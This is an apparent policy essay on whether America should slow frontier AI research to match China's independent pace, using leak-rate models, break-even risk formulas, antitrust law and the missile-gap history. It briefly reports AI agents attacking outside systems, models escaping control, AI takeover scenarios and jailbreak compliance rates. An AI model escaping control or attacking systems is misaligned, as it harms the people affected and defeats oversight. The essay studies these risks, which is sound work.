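In the last row, with *h* at 0.5, a leader that halves the leak rate can slow to three quarters of full speed and keep its six-step lead. If it halves the leak rate and stays at full speed, its lead grows to twelve steps.

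All the rows assume that nobody steals the leader's current weights and that the rival's own research does not speed up. Neither is certain, so a prudent leader would add a margin to *h*.

A leader can also regain a lead it lost to a slowdown. With *h* at 0.5, a six-month pause shrinks the gap from six steps to 1.3. If the leader then races, the gap recovers to 4.3 steps after a year and 5.4 after two. The slowdown seriously hurts the leader only if something important happens while the lead is small, such as a war or the arrival of an AI so powerful that whoever has it first can stop the others.

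This recovery depends on the equation's assumption that leads fade rather than compound. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between a leader and a follower affect one another, and when this feedback makes a temporary lead last. If profits from better AI buy more chips, and the chips produce better AI, even a short slowdown could set the leader back further than the table suggests. In the report's simulations, 82 of 4,000 runs ended in permanent economic dominance through accumulation alone, after a median of about fourteen and a half years. The cause was overwhelmingly a lead in hardware. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, led to dominance in a median of about ten years and sometimes in as few as three. On those figures, ordinary growth rarely makes a lead permanent, and takes a long time when it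 does. A leader that slows its research but keeps building data centres would also keep its hardware lead, the advantage that mattered most in the accumulation runs.

Chips also complicate the meaning of a constant *h*. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months in both countries, which doubles the speed of research each year even if models get no better at helping with it. If that happened, the rival's independent rate would double each year too. A leader that stayed at half of today's full speed would soon be too slow, but it would stay ahead if it kept raising its pace to half of its new full speed. It is therefore better to express the matching pace as a fraction of the leader's full speed at the time.

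The equation also does not account for how the rival might respond. A real rival might respond to an American slowdown by buying more chips or by slowing down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which research creates a risk of disaster for everyone. It also allows for a delay between when developers make progress and when others can observe it. A leader could then mistake a rival that was holding back its best model for one that had slowed down.

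The slowest pace that keeps a country in the lead may not be the safest. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. The calculation assumes that the danger ends once either country reaches the most advanced AI, and that the rival learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the leader slows to about 13% of full speed, the slowest pace that keeps it in front until it finishes, the chance is 72%. At 22% of full speed, it is 57%. The slower pace makes the leader's own AI much safer, but it also gives the rival's less careful programme more time to go wrong before the leader finishes.

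## The argument for matching and the objections to each premise

A leader that advances at its rival's independent rate stays ahead, but that isn't enough reason to choose this speed. People who most fear AI takeover will want to go slower, and those who most fear China will want to go faster. The argument for matching has to address both concerns, and it needs five premises.

1. The rival will not stop if the leader does.
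2. The rival can advance from where it stands without new help from the leader.
3. Being overtaken is worse than the added risk of continuing.
4. Going faster than the rival buys no lasting lead, because the leader's work leaks.
5. The leader's companies can hold a common pace.

If all five premises are true, the leader should match its rival's pace. Premises 1 and 2 imply that a rival will eventually overtake a leader that pauses permanently. Under premise 3, being overtaken is the worse outcome, which rules out pausing. Premise 4 rules out racing, provided that faster progress is also more dangerous. Without premise 5, nobody could carry out the policy.

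| If it turns out that | The leader should |
|---|---|
| The rival would stop too | Pause |
| The rival cannot advance alone | Pause, and keep its lead |
| Being overtaken is the lesser evil | Pause, even if it loses first place |
| Extra speed buys a lasting lead | Race, or build up a lead and then spend it |
| The companies cannot hold a common pace | Fix that first, because they will race in the meantime |

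### Whether the rival would stop

People who think China would never stop often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the AI version to attack it, arguing that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about its own interests. They score each outcome from a state's point of view, then revise the scores twice.

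| Scores | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the value of winning | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With the first set of scores, a state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice in both cases.

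The second set lowers the score for a mutual race because racing increases several risks. Misaligned AI could take over. Someone could use obedient AI to seize power, or a country that expected to lose the race could start a war to prevent that. Rapid change could wear down institutions until they collapse. People could also hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do. Solving alignment would directly address only the first risk.

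The third set lowers the value of winning. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. If winning is worth less, racing while the other side holds back scores no better than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because even with the third set of scores, racing is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races. A state that saw any chance that its rival would race would still race. The argument depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

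The scores can show how large this effect would have to be, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only their order matters. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if the first state does. The first state then expects 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2 from racing. If it holds back and the rival is 60% likely to race, it expects 3 − 3 × 0.6, which is also 1.2. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is.

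There is some evidence that China is not racing in their sense. They point out that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models had open weights. Lohn also thinks China is running a different race from America's. Astral Codex Ten calls China's strategy "fast follow". China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it accepts models a year or two behind America's and tries to win by putting them to work sooner in factories, robots and drones.

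Some of the people promoting the idea of a race have a stake in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, telling the new president that America had to win "the AI War". Washington may provoke the race it fears if it acts on that belief.

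However, premise 1 only requires Chinese developers to keep improving their models during an American pause, and a fast follower would do that without racing. They would also have a strong commercial reason to continue, because customers would soon prefer their models to those of the paused companies.

China's leaders might stop if they thought the next model threatened their power. The Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has good reason to fear an AI it cannot control, and Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay under human control. But Moonshot has since released a stronger model. AI Futures Project thinks a deal could change China's choice. In *AI 2040*, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which removes much of the reason to race ahead. Until there is a deal, premise 1 is probably true.

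An error here does less harm to a matching leader than to the others. If China unexpectedly slows down, a matching leader can slow down too, whereas a racing leader has already taken the risk of racing.

### Whether the rival can advance alone

The evidence on chips, methods and distillation put China's independent rate between a third and nine tenths of full American speed. Some of the best reasons to favour the lower end come from those who worry most about China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese models are close to American ones because of talented researchers, loopholes in the export controls on chips, and large-scale distillation. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese developers have also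 said that they may fall further behind because they don't have enough chips.

This evidence supports tighter export controls, which is why Anthropic presents it. But it also suggests that Chinese developers would advance slowly if they had nothing new to copy, and that America could therefore slow down a good deal without losing its lead.

No pause is safe forever, but a rival that managed only a tenth of a step a month would need at least 15 months to close a six-step gap. Premise 2 would then be true, and the leader could still pause for the extra year of alignment work that Amodei wants and lose only part of its lead. But if the rival managed half a step a month, which is the best guess, a paused leader would lose first place in 8 to 12 months.

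### How bad a Chinese lead would be

Much of the case for staying ahead concerns what the Chinese state would do with the best AI. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go. Powerful AI could remove that limit. China already uses facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, and has exported such technology to other autocratic governments.

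The military argument is that new abilities could reach the battlefield within weeks. The Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had first built a model like Claude Mythos Preview, China's government would have been the first to use a system that autonomously finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

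Anthropic also expects Chinese developers to be less careful. As of 2025, only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If the two countries were nearly level in AI, companies in both would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly.

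Opponents of any slowdown start from the same fears. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins" and saw two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thought Amodei's plan threatened both.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, thinks both sides of this dispute have skipped a step. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he quotes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He calls this "more asserted than demonstrated". To turn a higher test score into drones, a country still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and keep the supply lines open. One country might have the best model for mathematics while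 the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. A lead is dangerous only if it lets one side do something that the other can't counter, that works at scale and that outlasts the next model release.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei worries that AI could escape human control, but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. A very large American lead could itself be dangerous, because Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

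These objections weaken some of Anthropic's points more than others. The surveillance in Xinjiang does not need the world's best model, and if China is five months behind, it can automate repression five months later. Premise 3 depends on how much worse things get when China goes from just behind to just ahead, and repression inside China may get very little worse. Hacking is a better example, because whoever first has a much better model can attack before defenders have used a similar model to repair their software.

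Even there, America would have a second line of defence. Parrack calculates that with nine times China's computing power and models about as good, America could run about nine times as many AIs, enough for several defenders against every attacker. If both countries used the same amount of computing power for research, equal to half of China's total, America would have about 17 times more left than China for everything else.

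The evidence about carelessness is also mixed. Refusing malicious requests prevents misuse by customers, but it is weak evidence that a developer can keep control of its own AI. OpenAI's agents made up the swarm that attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026.

Bauschard nevertheless agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and should keep up with it in AI. The objection can sensibly be read as a claim that falling a few months behind would do moderate harm, and severe harm only if AI was about to speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly became a large one.

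### A break-even test

Premise 3 compares two risks, so the answer depends on how large they are. Five quantities are enough for a rough test.

- *rM* is the risk of catastrophe if the leader matches.
- *rP* is the risk if the leader pauses and nobody overtakes it.
- *rR* is the risk if the rival takes the lead.
- *v* is the further loss from a rival's lead, such as lost security or freedom, as a share of the loss from a catastrophe.
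- *o* is the chance that the rival overtakes a paused leader.

To begin with, assume that nobody overtakes a leader that matches, so its expected loss is just *rM*. A paused leader has a chance of 1 − *o* of keeping its lead and facing *rP*, and a chance of *o* of losing it and facing *rR* + *v*. Matching is the better choice if

*o* > (*rM* − *rP*) / (*rR* + *v* − *rP*)

The numerator is the safety the leader gives up by continuing, and the denominator is how much worse a pause turns out if the rival overtakes the leader.

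Suppose, using invented numbers, that *rM* is 0.2, *rP* is 0.1, and *rR* and *v* are both 0.3. The break-even point is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, so the leader should match if pausing carries more than a 20% chance of losing the lead. The table shows how the break-even point moves when one input changes by five percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Input | Five points lower | Five points higher |
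|---|---|---|
| Risk when matching, *rM* | 10% | 30% |
| Risk when a pause holds, *rP* | 27% | 11% |
| Risk if the rival leads, *rR* | 22% | 18% |
| Further loss from a rival's lead, *v* | 22% | 18% |

The choice between matching and pausing depends most on the risk under matching, followed by the risk under a successful pause. How much safer a pause would be than steady progress at China's pace is a question about alignment research. Small disagreements about how badly China would behave hardly change the result, although the public debate is mostly about that.

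Large disagreements about China do matter. Taking Bauschard's objection to its extreme and setting *v* at zero gives a break-even point of 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary, which is another reason to set *v* low.

The chance of losing the lead depends mainly on the length of the pause. China is unlikely to catch up in less time than the observed gap, which was probably four to seven months in mid-2026. For a pause of three months, *o* is close to zero, and pausing is better if it reduces the risk at all. For a pause with no end date, *o* is close to one unless China stops too. Matching is then better as long as *rM* is below *rR* + *v*. A leader with a large enough lead could therefore pause briefly and still follow a matching policy. The two policies conflict only once the lead has shrunk to the minimum the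 leader will tolerate.

A similar comparison works for racing. Suppose the leader may misjudge its rival, so that matching carries a 10% chance of losing the lead and racing carries none. With the same invented inputs, the expected loss from matching rises from 0.2 to 0.24 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6). Racing is better only if it raises the risk of catastrophe by less than four percentage points over matching.

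AI Futures Project gave illustrative risks of catastrophe of 75% at full speed and around 40% under strict limits that keep America ahead. With those figures, even if being overtaken means certain catastrophe, matching China's pace is safer than racing unless the matching leader has more than a 58% chance of being overtaken. Under the same assumption, a reader who puts the full-speed risk at 2% reaches the opposite conclusion, because a 10% chance of being overtaken is more dangerous than racing.

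### Whether extra speed buys a lasting lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win in AI. The belief makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, and Abiri argues that AI abilities spread too fast for that. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

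Abiri takes that figure from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, and it reflects early 2025, when the gap was at its smallest. The gap had widened again by November, and the American lead has not disappeared.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. At the present leak rate, racing maintains a lead of about six months but doesn't enlarge it, while slowing to the rival's independent rate gradually uses up the lead. The leader has to consider what it would do with those months.

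The essayist Gwern puts that question to supporters of an AI race in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. Suppose America reaches AGI a year or two before China. China would then know that AGI is possible and have a strong reason to hurry. America could use its lead to sabotage Chinese projects, demand a ban backed by air strikes, appease China by sharing the technology, or enjoy rapid economic growth until the Chinese AIs arrive. Gwern doubts that supporters have chosen any of these options or that a government would carry it out. America was in a similar position after building the atomic bomb. It had raced against a German project that turned out not to be a serious rival, and its success made the Soviet Union want a bomb too.

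Anthropic has a partial answer. It describes a continuing contest with no finish line, in which the leading countries shape the rules. It argues that with a lead of 12 to 24 months, democracies could negotiate with China about safety from a position of strength. But its plan for getting that lead is to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and spread AI faster through democratic economies. Chip controls slow China's own progress and stopping distillation reduces leaks, and both would work just as well if American research ran at half speed.

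Another answer is that the leader can use its lead to work on safety. That is a good use of the lead, but it requires the leader to slow down at some point, so the argument only supports postponing the slowdown. If the lead has already settled at a steady size, racing further won't give the leader any more time for safety work.

The most serious answer to Gwern is that in an intelligence explosion, with AI improving itself very quickly, a lead of a few months at the right moment could turn into complete dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have three replies. First, dominance may require AI that is many levels better than the rival's. Second, a rival that expects this can steal the model or attack the data centres, and leading companies are far from being able to stop theft by a determined state. Third, the faster AI improves, the more likely it is that no human government controls the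 result. They admit that these replies are not conclusive, since companies might, for instance, use AI to secure their systems, and then leads would last longer.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying methods or distilling models. Slowing down gives companies time to improve their security, and without better security the lead is unreliable however fast they move.

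Critics who say a slowdown would help China rarely estimate by how much. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the effect of the safety laws proposed so far. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. If the same work cost OpenAI $25 million, it would add about 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6, which would probably be at least $25 billion. People in AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%, and Alexander allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. This 2% total is the basis for the estimate that a tenfold advantage in computing power would shrink only to about 9.8-fold.

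Chip policy affects America's lead far more than safety rules do. Alexander cites projections for 2026 in which the United States adds 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If America sold China its advanced chips openly, the ratio could fall to about two. Some safety rules might help America keep its lead. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights.

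This estimate is a reply to critics who oppose testing and disclosure. It doesn't cover matching, which could mean running American research at half speed and would use up much more than 2% of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. America has room to slow down if it uses those other ways, but it may have none if it sells China the chips instead.

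### Whether the companies can hold a common pace

American companies have called for coordination but have not yet shown that they can keep to a shared limit. The main reason to think they could is that when a limit applies to every company, none of them loses customers to less careful competitors by following it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that at the time of the proposal, Amodei's company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position might prefer a limit that also keeps its competitors behind it.

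This is a good reason to keep the companies from choosing the number themselves, but not to go without a limit. Amodei calls for a law in his November essay, and a law would also bind companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

A shared limit could still be too high. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front of the field by arguing that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices, though he admits that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the companies could all keep to the limit and still move at a pace that is dangerous for every one of them.

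Open weights make a common pace harder to enforce. Leavy points out that Amodei's plan assumes each model has an owner who can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Strict rules could drive American developers out of open models, where China already leads. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. A limit that applied only to models more capable than the best one already public would avoid most of this problem, because open-weight developers could keep catching up.

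### When both sides would probably lose control

The argument for matching assumes that the leader gains something by staying in front. Suppose instead that tests give the next model an 80% chance of escaping control, whoever builds it. A successful pause would keep the risk at 10%. China would probably lose control of the model too, so a Chinese lead would do little further harm, and *v* falls to 0.05. With these inputs, also invented, the break-even point is 0.7 / 0.75, or 93%. If *v* is zero, the break-even point is 100%, and matching is never better than pausing.

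If the leader builds the model, it will probably cause the catastrophe itself. If the leader stops, the rival may also stop, or fail, or take long enough for someone to find a way to control the model. Leaks strengthen the case for stopping, because a leader that builds the model also helps the rival build it sooner.

A leader that followed the matching rule mechanically would make the wrong choice here, because it would advance whenever its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the mistake using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, a developer is safe while its AI's capabilities stay below the highest level the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that the AI is about to exceed that level, but this doesn't help a developer that has promised to keep pace with a rival.

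The leader may reply that it is more careful than its rival. If the risk is 60% when the leader builds the model and 90% when the rival does, the break-even point falls from 93% to 59%. A leader that thought its rival was 70% likely to go ahead should then build the model first, even though doing so would probably end in catastrophe. Both countries can reason this way, each convinced that it is the more careful one, and so both can rush to build a model that neither should build. A leader that relies on this reply needs strong evidence that its methods for keeping control are better, which Anthropic's figures on published safety tests and malicious requests do not provide.

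Amodei accepts a limit of this sort. He rejects pausing in the November essay but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment does not depend on what China does. Matching is therefore defensible only for models that the leader has a good chance of controlling. Without that chance, being overtaken is no longer the worse outcome, and the leader should stop even if its rival does not.

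## How a matching policy would work and how it could fail

Even if the leader can probably control its next model, it can match its rival's pace only if someone estimates how fast the rival would progress on its own and holds every American company to a limit based on that estimate. No country has tried this. The policy would require repeating four steps.

| Step | Who could do it | Power it needs |
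|---|---|---|
| Estimate how fast China would advance alone | Intelligence agencies, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testers | The agencies can already gather intelligence abroad. To judge how much leaks, they also need American companies' security and account records. |
| Set a common ceiling | A federal agency | A law that lets it limit how fast companies improve their models |
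| Check that companies obey | Evaluators inside the companies, as in Amodei's proposal | A right to see unreleased models and records of chip use, with penalties for hiding them |
| Revise the ceiling on fixed dates | The same agency | Authority to raise or lower the ceiling without going back to Congress |

The last power matters because Congress is slow. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) points out that lawmaking gets difficult once a bill takes longer to pass than a new generation of models takes to build. Leicht also expects politicians to slow AI down one way or another. If nobody has prepared good tools, they will use blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning new models.

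### Turning a pace into a rule

A regulator has to limit something it can count or test. It can't order a company to advance 0.6 steps a month, because nobody knows in advance how much better the next model will be. Leicht describes three kinds of rule and would combine them. Input limits restrict the resources, mainly computing power, that go into improving models. Safety gates make a company meet a safety standard before it goes further. Speed limits cap how much progress a company can make at a time.

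If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a company doing research at 60% of full speed needs 36% of its usual research chips. A company that normally uses half its computing power for research would have to cut that share to 18%. Leicht thinks companies could game such limits fairly easily. For example, they might record an experiment as safety research or generate training data on chips reserved for customers. The limit also loosens as AI gets better at research, because the same chips then produce more progress.

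A waiting period, by contrast, slows research proportionally more as research gets faster. Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed legal minimum is 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days and is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company needs 180 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most 50%. If AI shortens the cycle to 60 days, a 90-day wait can lengthen it by up to 150%.

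A safety gate stops a model that fails its tests, whatever China is doing. A matching policy needs this gate for when the leader would probably lose control of its next model.

### Why the companies can't just agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit, filed within about ten days of Amodei's first essay, claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers.

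AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

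Specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view among the antitrust experts who replied was that the companies need guidance instead. The companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

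Another expert doubted that agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected that defence. A business review letter states only the department's intentions, so customers could still sue.

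Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests. But sharing test methods is much easier to defend than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The safest way to set a shared limit is through a federal law, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors. Courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for such a law, so the companies can ask for a limit as long as the government decides its level.

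### Measuring China's pace

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes how to measure the American lead among its roughly 400 open research questions. A matching policy requires measuring how fast China would progress on its own, which is even harder.

Released models are the easiest evidence to get, but their scores reflect whatever has leaked, and the developer decides when to publish. Chip counts are more useful for estimating the independent rate, because the supply of chips limits how much research a country can do. The counts omit smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they don't show how well engineers use the chips they have. Job advertisements and research papers show what a company is working on and which specialists it lacks, but not whether the work succeeds.

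Spies could in principle find out about models that Chinese companies haven't released. But outsiders can't check secret intelligence, sources can be wrong or stop reporting, and officials can choose which reports to believe.

Unreleased models are the largest blind spot, and a recent example comes from the United States. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's main conclusion, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

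Someone who looked only at public models could have missed this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that those models are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That explanation fails when unreleased models are included. American officials who judge China by the models Moonshot and Zhipu publish could make the same mistake. The error is probably small while Chinese developers publish their models within weeks of finishing them, but it would grow quickly if Beijing began to keep the best ones for itself.

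### An estimate that is too high or too low

Suppose again that the leader is six steps ahead, that the rival's true independent rate is half a step a month, and that leaks close a twelfth of the gap each month. The leader only wants to stay in front, so it sets its ceiling at its estimate of the rival's rate plus a safety margin of 0.1 steps a month.

The high estimate below, 0.9, is the top of the range that fits the evidence. The low estimate, 0.2, is Gan's figure for a six-month lead.

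| Estimate of the rival's rate | Ceiling | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (too high) | 1.0 | 6 steps | 6 steps | The leader races |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.6 | 4.1 steps | 3 steps | The lead settles at 1.2 steps |
| 0.2 (too low) | 0.3 | 2.7 steps | 0.7 steps | The rival draws level after 15 months |

The leader with the high estimate takes twelve steps in the first year, although 7.2 would have kept it ahead. It never discovers its mistake, because leaks keep the rival moving at the leader's speed.

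The leader does discover that its estimate was too low, but late. A leader that estimates the rival's own rate at 0.2 has to assume larger leaks to explain how the rival kept up before, so it expects its lead to shrink to 3.1 steps after six months. The lead actually shrinks to 2.7 steps, and no current test could detect the difference. After a year, the leader expects a lead of 1.8 steps but has 0.7, a difference that is easier to notice. If it then goes to full speed, its lead is back to four steps a year later.

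A leader might therefore prefer to err toward a low estimate and review it often, because it can correct an underestimate as long as research speeds stay roughly constant.

### When AI speeds up the research

METR's figure of two is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

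*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress requires researchers' labour to speed up by much more than two times. Progress depends on training chips as well as new methods, so new methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double it. Finding new methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten times, because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

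A ceiling can go out of date quickly under these conditions. If China's independent rate doubled from 0.5 to 1.0 over a year, it would pass a ceiling of 0.6 after about three months. A new ceiling set 0.1 above China's rate at the end of that year would last only seven weeks. Leicht similarly worries about oversight through regular reports, and about what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

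Outside reviews can be too slow for a matching policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that finding on November 5, nearly four months later, so a regulator who waited for it would have acted after the three-month margin ran out.

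A gap can also become too large to close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's research speed doubles with every six steps it advances, and that nothing leaks. China is three steps ahead of America, which is moving at half a step a month. China's lead grows to about five steps after six months, eight after nine and fourteen after eleven. America could respond by quadrupling its research chips, which would double its speed. It catches up if it does this within the first seven months, but not if it waits longer.

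The evidence that AI speeds up research so far comes from one American company with far more chips than its Chinese competitors. If AI speeds up only American research, the lead widens and the ceiling can stay low. A matching policy is in danger once Chinese developers have comparable AI researchers and enough chips to run them.

### Slower releases, same research

If the ceiling covered only released models, companies could obey it and keep racing internally. The public would see progress slow while unreleased models kept speeding up the research.

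A company's public statements are a poor check on how much AI is speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have led readers to think the acceleration was smaller than Anthropic privately believed.

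Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable when methods leak so easily. It means inspectors have to see more than the public does, and the public has to take their conclusions partly on trust.

Hidden research would also distort the estimate of China's speed. Slower releases would give Chinese developers less to distil, but hackers and departing staff could still pass on unreleased methods. Chinese models would then keep improving while America appeared to have slowed. Officials who didn't know about the hidden work would conclude that China was advancing on its own and raise the ceiling.

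### When both sides add a margin

China could adopt a matching policy too. Suppose, for simplicity, that nothing leaks and both countries have slowed to 0.2 steps a month, although China could manage 0.5 and the United States 1.0. Every three months, one of them reviews its pace and, to be safe, sets it 0.1 above the other's.

| Month | Who reviews | American pace | Chinese pace |
|---|---|---|---|
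| 0 | Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | China | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 | United States | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 9 | China | 0.4 | 0.5, its limit |
| 12 | United States | 0.6 | 0.5 |

After a year, China is going as fast as it can, and the United States has reached the pace it would have chosen if China had never slowed down. If China adds a margin but the United States matches exactly, China still reaches its limit after 15 months. An honest overestimate of 0.1 has the same effect as a deliberate margin.

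The two governments could avoid this by each aiming for an acceptable gap between them instead of a particular speed. If the United States insists on being at least three steps ahead and China insists on being at most six behind, any gap from three to six satisfies both, and neither has to speed up. If China instead insists on being at most two steps behind, no gap satisfies both, and they race. Compatible aims work only if each side can verify what the other has built well enough to tell how large the gap is.

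### The missile gap

Officials may also overstate a rival's progress because they want to go faster. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960, and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give higher figures than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election.

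By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The real number was probably about four. The United States had been ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

The forecast of 500 was at least twenty times too high. A much smaller exaggeration would defeat a matching policy, because raising the estimate of China's independent rate from 0.5 to 0.9 is enough to make the leader race. Supporters of a slowdown are tempted instead to choose a low figure. Photographs could settle the argument about missiles because launch sites are large and in the open. Satellites can also find data centres, but they can't show how good the models inside are.

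### Theft and escalation in simulation games

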